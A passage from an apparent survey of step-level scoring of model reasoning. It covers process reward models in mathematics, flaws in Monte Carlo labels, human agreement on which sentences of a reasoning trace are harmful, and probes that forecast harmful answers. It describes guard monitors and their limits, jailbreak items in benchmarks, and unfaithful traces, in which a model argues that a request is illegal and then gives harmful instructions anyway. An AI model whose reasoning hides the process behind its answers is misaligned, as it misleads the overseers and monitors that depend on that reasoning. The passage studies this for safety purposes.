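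The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM scores 75.8 on *ProcessBench* and 74.6 on PRMBench, which contains planted errors of set types. But a 72-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues (2025) released almost two years earlier scores 78.3 on *ProcessBench* from prefixes alone, and the comparison table in *GPRM* omits it. A larger model can apparently compensate for not seeing the later steps. To use GPRM during guided search, a system must first complete every candidate so that GPRM has later steps to read. This takes more compute and makes the score depend on the model that writes those steps.

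The strongest general models now judge complete proofs very well. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 tells correct from incorrect proofs with 98% accuracy. The tested models do much worse when they must also explain each step.

*FaithSieve* (2026) also shows a gap between detecting a flawed proof and locating its error. It gives GPT-5.4 formal evidence about the steps of a proof and asks for the first error. On 350 Olympiad proofs, the system detected 189 of the 197 flawed ones (96%) but identified the wrong step in 43 of these, so it located the error in 74% of the flawed proofs. It also wrongly flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs, down from 33 when GPT-5.4 judged them without the formal evidence.

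Judging a proof step by step can even reduce accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares several prompts for judging whole proofs and finds that a step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. The paper suggests that the model missed structure elsewhere in the proof that resolves an apparent inconsistency. Skill at writing proofs also doesn't guarantee skill at checking them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) concludes from its error analysis that a model may avoid a mistake in its own proof and still overlook it in another.

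In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems and found that they detected errors markedly less well than in mathematics. PRMs tended to overlook errors, while general models tended to flag too many. For agents, the meaning of the label is also less clear. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that developers have to estimate it from what happens later.

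### How Monte Carlo labels go wrong

Monte Carlo labelling also estimates a step's label from what happens later. It can label a wrong step correct if the model later recovers, or a correct step wrong if the model makes a mistake afterwards.

Suppose a wrong step on an easy problem and a sound step on a hard one both lead to the right answer in 10% of continuations. If a step is labeled "correct" when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, each step has a 57% chance of getting that label, since $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. The wrong step therefore has a 57% chance of being mislabeled, and the sound step has a 43% chance. Requiring more successes makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Sampling more continuations can't distinguish the two steps either, because they have the same true success rate.

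Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of labels by training a PRM on each. The last column gives the average accuracy when the PRM picks the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | *ProcessBench* | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

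The model trained on human labels detected errors best, with less than a third of the data. Its advantage was largest on hard problems. The Monte Carlo model scored higher on GSM8K, 74.0 to 68.2, but lower on the harder Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3.

The order reverses in the last column, but the differences are small, and all three models did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Choosing the best of eight rewards a right answer however the solution reached it, so a scorer isn't penalized for overlooking bad steps in a solution with a right answer. *ProcessBench* contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of them and the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%, a difference that testing only by ranking would have missed.

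To fix this, the researchers kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge model put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on the filtered data did much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and this method produced the 72-billion-parameter model that scores 78.3.

Part of the trouble is that Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a model that estimates this chance a *value model*, and distinguish it from a PRM, which judges the current step. Forecast harm differs from harm already present in the same way. If the model continuing the reasoning recovers from a wrong step 60% of the time, 0.6 is a correct forecast but a poor judgement of the step. Similarly, a harm scorer trained on sampled continuations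 would be a poor measure of harm already present, because it would learn to give a low score to a prefix that contains dangerous details if the model usually goes on to refuse.

Even as forecasts, the labels hold only for the model that wrote the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), two models labeled the steps of the same 1,000 solutions by this method. Their labels matched on 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

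### Recovery after a mistake

Most early PRMs learned from data that stopped at the first error. That made sense when language models rarely corrected their own mistakes, but current reasoning models often do. Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In the first set every step was correct, and in the second each solution contained a mistake that was later corrected. From the first set to the second, the share of solutions accepted as correct fell from 98% to 88% for the best PRM, from 93% to 59% for another, and from 79% to 27% for the third.

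The PRMs may have judged the individual steps correctly despite the drop. The second set contains wrong steps, and a PRM is right to flag them, but it is a mistake to conclude from a wrong step that the whole solution will fail.

Yang and colleagues therefore label every step, using two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong too, which they call error propagation. A step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right, which they call error cessation. In this invented solution, the problem is to find $x^2$ given that $3x = 12$:

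| Step | First-error labelling | Propagation and cessation | Chance the reasoning is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. So x = 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 |
| 2. Then x² = 9 | No label | Wrong | 0.14 |
| 3. But 3 × 3 is 9, not 12, so x = 4 | No label | Right | 0.91 |
| 4. Then x² = 16 | No label | Right | 0.87 |

A PRM trained on labels of this kind reached an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, while the best of five alternatives reached 0.77. Some of that gain probably comes from the test, which labels steps after the first mistake as right or wrong. Some of the alternatives were never trained on such steps, so the test partly measures which labelling convention a model has learned.

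The last column of the table uses a method from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step: a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, that the step makes valid reasoning invalid, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, that it makes invalid reasoning valid again. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step $t$, then

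$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t$$

with $g_0 = 1$. The example assumes a break probability of 0.9 at step 1, a repair probability of 0.9 at step 3, and 0.05 for every other value. In guided search, the method did 5.6% better on average than a PRM from Zhang and colleagues (2025).

If the repair probability in this formula is always zero, $g_t$ is the product of all the $(1-\alpha_j)$, the same form as the product Lightman and colleagues used to score a solution. Zero is the right value when measuring harm already present in a visible answer, because a later refusal cannot undo it. A forecast of harm needs a nonzero repair probability so that it can fall again. Work on recovery in mathematics is therefore more useful for forecasting harm than for measuring harm already present.

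### Four premises in the argument from mathematics to harm

Step-level scoring has worked in mathematics, at least in part, and it is tempting to conclude that it will work for harm. That inference relies on four premises:

1. A step has a right label.
2. The label does not depend on later steps.
3. Someone can check the finished result.
4. One bad step spoils the whole.

One test case is a step from the standard proof that √2 is irrational: "Since n² is even, n is even." Another is a step from a model's reasoning after a user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home: "Two common cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed."

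A proof step has a right label because it either follows from the definitions or it doesn't. The disagreement in *ProcessBench* shows that experts struggle to find that label, not that none exists. Labels still depend partly on convention. Under the instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to other subjects, the labeller marks a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even if the step is true.

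Whether the gas step counts as harmful depends mostly on convention. The same sentence could appear on a safety leaflet, and nothing in chemistry settles the question. A written policy can settle it, and the step then has a correct label under that policy. The premise therefore holds in part for harm. How often people agree when they apply such a policy is a separate question.

**The label does not depend on later steps.** Nothing that comes later can make the inference about n invalid. Later steps can still help a reader judge which label is right. The assumption that √2 is a fraction looks like a mistake until the proof derives a contradiction from it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) separates the step where an error begins from the step where it becomes visible. On grade-school problems, a method based on this distinction located more errors than checking the whole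 solution at once for three of the four models tested, and as many for the fourth.

Harm already present and the forecast of harm both satisfy this premise by definition, since neither depends on the actual ending. A *hindsight label* does not, because it comes from someone who has read the later steps. That person may read the gas step as part of a warning if the trace goes on to warn the user, but as preparation if it goes on to give quantities. A scorer trained on such labels has to predict, from the prefix alone, a judgement that partly depends on the later steps.

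**Someone can check the finished result.** In mathematics, researchers use this check to produce Monte Carlo labels, find convincing wrong solutions worth labelling and grade ranking tests. Many problems also come with a worked solution. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych) labels steps by having a language model compare each one with that solution, and its PRM needed only about 16% as many training samples as the alternatives. Checking the final answer has limits, since half of the solutions with right answers on Omni-MATH contain a wrong step, and a proof has no final number to check.

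Harmfulness can't be checked the way a mathematical answer can, because there is no answer key and whether anyone gets hurt depends on events outside the text. Harm labels from sampled continuations therefore contain the errors of whatever judge scores the replies, in addition to the errors that Monte Carlo labels have in mathematics. This difference between the two subjects matters most, because the labels and tests that take little effort in mathematics both depend on checking answers against a key.

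The premise that one bad step spoils the whole holds only partly in mathematics. A proof with an invalid step proves nothing until someone repairs it, but a reasoning trace can recover from a bad step and still reach a right answer. The premise can hold more firmly for harm in a visible answer. If one paragraph gives usable instructions for making a toxic gas, a warning in the next does not make the response safe. For a trace that nobody reads, the premise holds only if harm in discarded reasoning counts.

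If every step of a proof is valid, the proof is valid, so multiplying step scores makes sense. But harmless steps can add up to a harmful response, so a scorer that looks at each step alone can judge every step correctly and still misjudge the response.

### Content that is harmful wherever it appears

The comparison so far may make harm look harder to judge than it is, because the gas step is a borderline case. Some content is harmful wherever it appears, such as a working synthesis route for a nerve agent or a stolen bank password next to its owner's name. A labeller can judge it without later steps or an answer key, and often without earlier steps. Steps in a proof are rarely so self-contained. Whether "So x = 4" is right depends on the solution it appears in, so the labeller has to follow everything before it.

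Such content can also be easier to label because the scorer doesn't have to check that it works. Almost nothing is lost if a guard blocks a plausible but faulty recipe for a nerve agent, whereas a mathematical verifier has to tell plausible faulty steps from sound ones. *ProcessBench* needed labellers with doctoral-level mathematics, but an ordinary reader can recognise a leaked password.

This argument is a good reason to expect that step-level scorers can measure some kinds of harm already present better than they measure correctness. It gives much less support to forecasts of harm, because little is left to predict once the synthesis route has been written. It also doesn't help with steps like the one about cleaning products, whose harmfulness depends on how the writer is using them. If the argument is right, annotators should agree readily about leaked passwords and weapon recipes, and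 much less about steps that discuss a danger without giving instructions.

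## Whether people and models agree on which steps are harmful

If careful readers disagree about which steps are harmful, a reward model that matches one reader's labels will look inaccurate to another. Several research teams have found fairly high agreement on harm labels, mostly for whole reasoning traces and in one case for single sentences. But part of that agreement may come from how the teams chose the traces and trained the annotators, and from letting annotators read to the end before they labelled a step.

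### Agreement beyond chance

The share of steps on which two people agree can mislead when most steps get the same label. Suppose two raters label 100 steps:

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 83 | 7 |
| First rater: harmless | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86% of the steps, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of the steps harmful, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. *Kappa* corrects for this:

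$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For these two raters, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. It is low because the second rater also calls harmless only three of the ten steps that the first rater calls harmless (bottom row of the table). If both raters had called half of the steps harmful, 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

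This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends to larger panels by counting how many pairs of raters agree. When four people split three to one on a step, three of the six pairs agree, so the step counts as 0.5 towards the observed agreement, $p_o$.

Both versions measure only consistency. Raters who all follow the same mistaken instruction can reach a kappa of 1.

### Sentence labels in HarmThoughts

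*HarmThoughts* offers the most detailed evidence about single steps. It divides 1,018 traces from four open models into 56,931 sentences and gives each sentence one of sixteen labels for its role in the trace. Ten labels count as harmful, including Refusal Suppression, for sentences that identify a reason to refuse but override it, and Domain Knowledge Elicitation, for sentences that supply harmful technical detail. Three labels count as safety-preserving, such as Safe Alternative, and three as neutral, such as Filler. About 69% of the sentences have a harmful label.

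People labelled only a small part of the dataset. Twelve candidates took a screening test, and the eight who scored above 60% became annotators, in two groups of four. One group labelled 359 sentences from seven traces, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. The other labelled 332 sentences from six traces, with a kappa of 0.80. If the sixteen labels were about as common in these sentences as in the whole dataset, two annotators would agree by chance on about 21% of sentences, and these kappas would mean that they agreed on about 79% and 84%.

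That is good agreement for sixteen labels, but a harm score depends mainly on the distinction between harmful and harmless. If one annotator chooses Domain Knowledge Elicitation and another chooses Obfuscation (advice on hiding the act), they still agree that the sentence is harmful, but if they split between Risk Acknowledgement and Performative Safety (a disclaimer attached to harmful help), they disagree about whether it is harmful at all. *HarmThoughts* gives a single kappa for each group, so agreement on harmful versus harmless could be higher or lower. The two figures also don't show whether people agree more readily about explicit instructions than about steps that merely discuss a danger.

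The annotators also seem to have worked on the same sentences the researchers used to develop the labels. The researchers developed their taxonomy by reviewing 691 sentences from 13 traces, and the two groups' samples add up to exactly those totals. Testing labels on the examples that inspired them tends to raise agreement. However, the annotators and researchers tightened the definitions after measuring kappa, so agreement under the final rules might be better, but there is no kappa for those rules on new sentences.

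A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the full dataset for about $22. Its prompt included 13 traces with human labels as examples. If these are the only traces people labelled, no human labels remained for testing the model's answers. The researchers instead compared how often people and the model used each label, and report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.035 bits, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. This check cannot detect errors on individual sentences. If one labeller calls only the first 50 of 100 sentences harmful and another calls only the last 50 harmful, the divergence is 0 even though they disagree on every sentence.

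The choice of traces also matters. *HarmThoughts* took them from a dataset in *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for which three language models judged whole traces. It kept only traces on which all three models agreed and the verdict was harmful or partly harmful, so it contains no contested or harmless traces.

In one human-labelled trace, a user asks about infecting someone with a sexually transmitted disease without their knowledge. The model mostly discusses testing, condoms and honest conversation between partners. Yet the agreed labels classify the fact that chlamydia often has no symptoms as harmful knowledge, and even the fact that some areas have limited access to healthcare. Both facts could appear in a public-health leaflet. Annotators who know that the request was malicious and that the trace received a partly harmful verdict may see ordinary facts as contributing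 to the harm.

The labels do not fit any single definition of a harm score. Domain Knowledge Elicitation is closest to harm already present. A sentence that suppresses a refusal may contain nothing dangerous, but it raises the forecast of harm. If both are labeled simply "harmful", the label describes a sentence's role in a harmful trace, and a scorer trained on it will mix present harm with forecast harm.

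### Labels that depend on the ending

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the machine labels with each full trace available, and some of the definitions require this. For example, *HarmThoughts* describes a sentence warning that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution. The correct label is Risk Acknowledgement (safety-preserving) if a refusal follows, but Performative Safety (harmful) if harmful help follows.

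Imagine 100 traces that are identical up to and including this warning. In 70 of them the model goes on to help, and in 30 it refuses. At the moment the model writes the warning, the possible scores are:

| | Traces that end in refusal | Traces that end in help |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already present in the warning | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast of harm | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hindsight label | Safety-preserving | Harmful |

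Suppose 100 reasoning traces begin with the same warning but continue differently, so that 70 of the warnings get one label and 30 get the other. Annotators who read each trace to the end could agree on every label, giving a kappa of 1. A reward model that sees only the shared prefix has to give the same score each time, so it can match at most 70 of the labels. In general, if a share $p$ of the continuations leads to the harmful label, the share of labels that a prefix scorer can match is at most the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. High agreement among people who know the ending is therefore weak evidence that a scorer could learn their labels from unfinished reasoning.

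Training would pull the score for the warning towards 0.70, as with labels inherited from whole responses. The score would then be a forecast, even though the labels seem to describe the current sentence.

It is hard to tell how many sentences this affects. Risk Acknowledgement and Performative Safety together cover 6.3% of the dataset, but the wording alone often shows which of the two applies. For example, the sample sentence "So maybe I should still discourage it but explain how it's done" can be labelled Performative Safety without reading further. Another rule that depends on later text affects more sentences. A sentence is labelled Task Decomposition, which counts as harmful, if it opens part of a plan that later sentences fill in, and neutral filler if it sets nothing up. These two labels cover 21.8% of sentences, although many of these are also clear from the wording alone.

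The screening test for annotators had the same problem. It presented sentences in isolation and emphasized telling Risk Acknowledgement from Performative Safety, although under the taxonomy that distinction depends on context. Candidates could lose points on such sentences because they lacked the context to classify them.

Showing annotators only the prefix would keep the ending from influencing their labels. It could also lower kappa, because some sentences are ambiguous when the model writes them, but the lower figure would be a more realistic guide to what a streaming guard can achieve. Comparing labels made with and without the ending on the same sentences would show how much of the measured agreement depends on knowing it.

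Another option is to label what a sentence states, regardless of what it later leads to. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) uses twenty labels and allows up to three per sentence. A sentence that calls something illegal is labelled as a legal concern, whether a refusal or harmful help follows. If it also details a harmful method, it can get another label. *HarmThoughts* criticises multiple labels for conflating distinct behaviours, but they spare annotators a choice that only the end of the reasoning can settle.

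Chacón Menke and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label all 52,473 sentences. Its prompt included the whole trace and the first five sentences of the final response, so the ending could influence every label. They report no comparison with human labels. Their traces complement those in *HarmThoughts* because most of the final responses are nearly harmless, with a median harm score of 0.008.

The sentence labels were tested against the harm scores of the final responses. Sentences detailing a harmful method were associated with responses scored 1.28 standard deviations more harmful, and sentences suggesting a safe alternative with responses scored 1.45 standard deviations less harmful. These results may not show that steps reveal how the response will end, because the labelling model had already read the beginning of that response and may have interpreted unclear sentences to fit it.

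### How well models reproduce the sentence labels

*HarmThoughts* compares methods by *macro F1*, the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, so Refusal Suppression, with 296 sentences, counts as much as Domain Knowledge Elicitation, with 22,310. The activation methods classify a sentence from the internal activations of the model that processes it, and the other methods use its text.

| Method | Task | Macro F1 |
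|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Harmful or safe | Above 0.85 |
| Other activation methods | Harmful or safe | 0.70–0.80 |
| Linear probes | Sixteen labels | 0.46–0.50 |
| Other activation methods | Sixteen labels | 0.25–0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given examples | Sixteen labels | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after fine-tuning | Sixteen labels | 0.64 |

The figures for activation methods are the best results across all the layers and components the researchers tried, so they may slightly overstate how well these methods work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of four models they tested without fine-tuning, and stronger models have come out since.

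Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reference labels, so every score in the table measures agreement with that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as Claude for about 70% of sentences. If Gemini used the labels in similar proportions to Claude, kappa would be about 0.62, lower than the 0.74 and 0.80 among people. The fine-tuned Llama matched Claude's label for 77% of sentences, a kappa of about 0.71 on the same assumption. A small model can thus learn to imitate a larger one almost as closely as trained people agree with each other, but it is unknown whether it would agree with those people equally well.

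Missing context may explain some of the errors, because a classifier that reads one sentence at a time lacks some of the information needed to assign labels that depend on context. *HarmThoughts* notes that its baselines treat each sentence independently and that access to the earlier trace might improve them substantially.

This description does not fit the linear probes. Their activations came from a pass over the prompt and the whole trace, but in models of this kind, the activations at each word depend only on the text up to that word, so the probes worked from the prefix. This makes them the closest thing in the paper to a step-level reward model for unfinished reasoning.

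The probes' score of more than 0.85 is the most encouraging result in the paper. The prefix apparently holds enough information to recover most of the harmful and safe labels, even though those labels involve hindsight. But the score comes only from traces that the judge models had already found at least partly harmful. A probe could do well on these traces by learning that factual statements are usually harmful. It would then flag the same kind of statement in an ordinary chemistry lesson, and the test would miss this mistake because it includes no harmless traces.

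Labelling rules also affect what researchers conclude about when harm begins in a trace. *HarmThoughts* finds the first sentence that carries out the harmful task and checks the five sentences before it. In 70% of the traces that reach this point, none of those sentences raises a safety concern, overrides one or makes excuses for the user. This suggests that harm often begins without warning, but Task Decomposition counts as carrying out the task, so a remark about planning can be labelled as the start of harm. In a trace about a tax scam, the start is the third sentence, where the model writes that it will think through the elements of such a scam. Only two sentences come before it, which leaves little room for a warning.

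### Agreement on whole traces

Most agreement figures are for whole traces. Li and colleagues (2025) rated traces as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. A trace counts as harmful if it gives details that someone could act on, and as potentially harmful if it gives partial or conceptual information. Three specialists in AI safety reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 in a pilot study and 0.75 on a test set of 2,200 traces. The final test set excludes traces that all three rated differently.

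In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same three levels for responses to images and text, and rated the question, reasoning and answer together. Three language models voted on each item first, and the kappa of 0.74 among three human experts covers only the items that the models had each rated differently. That agreement is impressive because people might find those items hard too, but the experts had first labelled 50 samples and discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. The kappa therefore shows that three trained specialists can apply a shared standard to items that divide models, but not that other people would have chosen that standard.

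How often a labeller agrees with experts depends heavily on its instructions. Xiang and colleagues had one model label the same 150 items under several sets of instructions and compared the results with expert labels. With their full instructions, the model matched the experts on 90% of items. Without worked examples, it matched them on 85%, and without the requirement to write an analysis first, on 79%. With the default instructions for Llama Guard, a widely used family of guard models, it matched them on 62%.

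People and models can agree closely when they follow the same instructions. In the same project, the majority vote of three models matched the expert label on 95% of 150 test items. The labeling method may account for some of this agreement, because the experts produced the test labels by auditing provisional labels from the models' votes.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Three language models labelled prompts, traces and final responses as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was kept. People then relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen items. The kappa compares their labels with the models' majority label, so it doesn't measure how well people agree with each other. The annotators also had to name attack strategies and risk categories, and the paper doesn't specify which tasks the kappa covers.

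| Source | What the raters labelled | Whose labels the figure compares | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmThoughts* | Single sentences, sixteen labels | Annotators within two groups of four | 0.74 and 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Mostly whole traces, three levels | Three specialists | 0.72 and 0.75 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Whole responses with their traces, only where models split three ways | Three specialists | 0.74 |
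| Wu and colleagues | Prompts, whole traces and final responses | People and a majority of three models | 0.84 |

The kappa values in the table are similar, but they come from different tasks, so ranking the datasets by them would be misleading. Only *HarmThoughts* directly concerns single steps, which matters because two people can agree that a trace is unsafe and still blame different sentences.

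Guard models are worse at judging reasoning traces than prompts or final responses. Across the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested, the average F1 was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for final responses and 66.3% for traces. One possible reason is that the guards judged each trace without the final response, which the labelling models and the people could see. Hindsight can therefore affect whole-trace labels too. Another possible reason is a lack of suitable training data. A three-billion-parameter guard that Li and colleagues (2025) trained on traces reached an F1 of 91.8% on their own test set, about 16 points higher than GPT-4o.

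Identifying the harmful part of a trace appears to be much harder than judging whether the trace is unsafe. The best guard in the *TRACE* tests reached an F1 of 84.3% on that judgement. When Wu and colleagues compared its explanations with the reference evidence, the overlap in words was only 14.9%. Word overlap is a harsh measure, because the reference evidence consists of exact quotations and a guard may explain a correct judgement in different words.

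The reference evidence is also open to dispute. In one case, a jailbreak prompt contains a request for psychological strategies that people might misuse to intimidate others. The evidence against the trace includes the model's remark that it has a list and needs to structure its ideas. A guard model rated the trace safe on the grounds that the discussion was educational, and the benchmark counts that rating as an error. A reader who ignored the jailbreak might well rate the trace safe too.

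### When trace and sentence labels conflict

*HarmThoughts* presents two pairs of traces as evidence that a safer final output can hide more harmful reasoning. In one pair, 62.5% of the sentences in the trace with the safer rating are harmful, compared with 41.7% in the other.

However, the output scores in *HarmThoughts* appear to be the ratings that the *Reasoning Shield* dataset gives to the traces themselves. Counting 1 for each of the 785 harmful traces and 0.5 for each of the 233 partly harmful ones gives 901.5, exactly the total that *HarmThoughts* reports. If the scores do rate the traces, the two pairs contain no evidence about final responses. Evidence that safe answers can follow harmful reasoning would then have to come from studies that rated the reasoning and the answers separately, such as *Chain of Risk*.

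The pairs would then show that two ways of labelling the same trace give different results, and both could be correct. The overall rating depends on whether the trace contains details that someone could act on. The share of harmful sentences counts a vague remark about planning the same as a working recipe, and it can be low even when one step is dangerous.

### "Unsafe" reasoning that is only illogical

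Definitions differ even more between papers. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor by giving a language model a detailed prompt to check each step of a trace as a model writes it. With the best of four models, the monitor located the first unsafe step in 84.88% of faulty traces, compared with 68.83% for a process reward model (PRM). This comparison does not show that prompted language models are better than PRMs at detecting harmful steps.

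Wang and colleagues (2026) use "unsafe" to mean reasoning that is illogical, wasteful or manipulated by an attacker. Their nine categories include calculation errors, loops and conclusions without supporting steps, and they explicitly treat harmful content as a separate matter. A flawless plan for a bank robbery would therefore not count as unsafe. The result belongs with the evidence on finding errors in mathematics.

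Even as a test of error detection, the study has gaps. The accuracy figure covers only traces that contain an error, and the researchers leave false alarms on sound reasoning for future work. The PRM was trained on mathematics, while some of the test traces come from other tasks such as reading comprehension. The set-up is the useful part for judging unfinished reasoning, because the monitor receives only the steps so far. The monitor is also instructed to ignore guesses and self-questioning and to flag only definite claims. A harm scorer may need a similar rule, because a model can raise a dangerous possibility in order to reject it.

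### Agreement within one panel

The kappas among people come from small panels whose members had often passed a test or trained together. The test for *HarmThoughts* excluded four of twelve candidates because their answers matched the intended labels too rarely. The *GuardTrace-VL* experts discussed their differences until none remained. Both procedures make sense for applying a written policy, but they also remove or retrain people who read the steps differently. A high kappa therefore does not show whether people of different nationalities, ages or professions would agree.

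Members of a panel can agree perfectly with each other and still disagree with people outside it. Suppose two groups of people label 100 steps. Everyone calls 40 of them harmful and another 40 harmless. The remaining 20 discuss drug use, and everyone in group A calls them harmful while everyone in group B calls them harmless. A panel drawn from either group alone has a kappa of 1. A member of A and a member of B agree on 80% of the steps, but they would agree on 48% by chance, so their kappa is 0.62.

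A reward model that reproduced group A's labels perfectly would score perfectly when tested against group A's raters. But it would flag 20 of the 60 steps that group B considers harmless, a false alarm rate of 33% by group B's labels. More data from group A could not reveal this disagreement. A majority vote in a mixed panel would not resolve it either, because the larger group would decide the labels for the 20 disputed steps.

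Developers could instead train on the share of raters who call a step harmful. With equal numbers from the two groups, each disputed step would score 0.5. A forecast would also give 0.5 to a trace that is equally likely to end in harmful help or a refusal. In that case, a guard can get a more certain forecast by waiting for the next few steps. Waiting doesn't help with the disputed steps, because the groups disagree about what counts as harmful, not about how the text will continue.

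## How early the harmfulness of the final response can be predicted

A guard that waits for a few more steps before deciding may let more of a harmful response through. How long it has to wait depends on how early the final response's harmfulness can be predicted from the partial response. In experiments on open models, forecasts of harm beat random guessing before the model had written anything, and they mostly improved gradually as the reasoning went on. It is harder to tell whether an early forecast uses any information from the response, because the prompt alone is often enough to predict the outcome.

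### Cutting a trace after every sentence

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and let each model write a complete trace. They then cut the trace after every sentence, made the model answer from each cut without thinking further, and had an automatic evaluator label each answer safe or unsafe. A trace of 33 sentences, the average in their main setting, yields 33 prefixes, each with a labeled answer.

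The main model, s1.1-7B, suits this test because it gives both safe and unsafe answers. Its developers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on about 1,000 science and mathematics solutions, which weakened its tendency to refuse but did not remove it. On StrongReject, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, about 27% of its answers were safe.

The researchers compared several ways of predicting the harmfulness label of the answer that follows a prefix of the reasoning. Their linear probe compresses the model's activations at the last token of the latest sentence to 50 numbers and fits a simple classifier to them. The other methods use the text rather than the activations.

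| Method | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Text | 52.1 |
| The benchmark's own harm classifier | Text | 51.8 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned for the task | Text | 43.6 |
| Random guesses at the base rate | – | 27.0 |

F1 here measures how well a method finds the safe answers, the rarer class. This makes the text methods look better than they are, because calling every answer safe would give 100% recall, 27% precision and an F1 of about 43. ModernBERT did no better than this baseline.

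People also did worse than the probe trained on 100 labelled examples. Seven computer science graduate students predicted the outcome for 60 traces. Those who first studied the same examples had an average F1 of 52, compared with 57 for those who did not. Studying the examples also seems to have lowered agreement among the students, with a kappa of 0.29 for those who studied them and 0.50 for the others. In interviews afterwards, the students said they relied on cues such as the length of the trace, and one reported finding no pattern.

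The probe had the highest F1 for all five models tested, though its F1 fell to 56 and 58 for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, a text classifier that checked each paragraph scored slightly higher than the probe for one of these two models and clearly higher for the other.

These labels describe what the model would answer if it had to answer immediately, but a forecast of harm has to cover the answer it gives after it finishes reasoning. Chan and colleagues tested this by keeping the label from the full trace and giving the probe only the beginning. F1 rose almost linearly, from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The pattern was almost the same for traces of up to 500 tokens and up to 4,000, so the share of the reasoning mattered more than the number of sentences. They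 conclude that a reliable prediction requires about half of the trace.

Chan and colleagues also varied how far ahead the probe had to predict. After 30 to 40 sentences, a probe could predict the harmfulness of an answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the F1 fell to between 35 and 40. Probes trained only to predict the harmfulness of the immediate answer did better at these distances than probes trained for each distance. They take this as a sign that the harmfulness of the final answer is often determined early. Cleaner labels may also have helped, because an answer 50 sentences later depends on everything the model writes in between.

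### Traces that do not match their answers

The text methods struggled because the text often suggested the wrong outcome. In one example, s1.1 considered both sides, wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, and then gave harmful instructions. In other cases, the trace looked harmful but the model refused. The students reported that words such as "illegal" were not consistently related to the outcome.

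Some of these errors come from using a score that measures harm already present in the trace to predict harm in the answer. The benchmark's harm classifier can judge the trace correctly and still mispredict the answer, for example when the harmful instructions first appear in the answer.

Chan and colleagues describe such traces as unfaithful, meaning that the text does not reflect the process that produces the answer. A trace with arguments on both sides could also be an accurate record of a model that might give either answer, but that alone would not explain why the probe does better than the text methods. The probe's better performance suggests that the activations contain information about the outcome that is missing from the text, or at least hard to extract from it.

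*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the reasoning trace and the final answer differ in harmfulness in seven newer reasoning models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They differed in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A scorer that only detects harm in the trace would therefore predict most outcomes correctly on this mix of prompts, so the mismatched cases are the main test of whether a scorer can forecast the harmfulness of the answer.

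### Newer probes

Chrabąszcz and colleagues calculate a probe's score at every token and track how the score changes over the sequence, which they call the probe trajectory. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% is chance.

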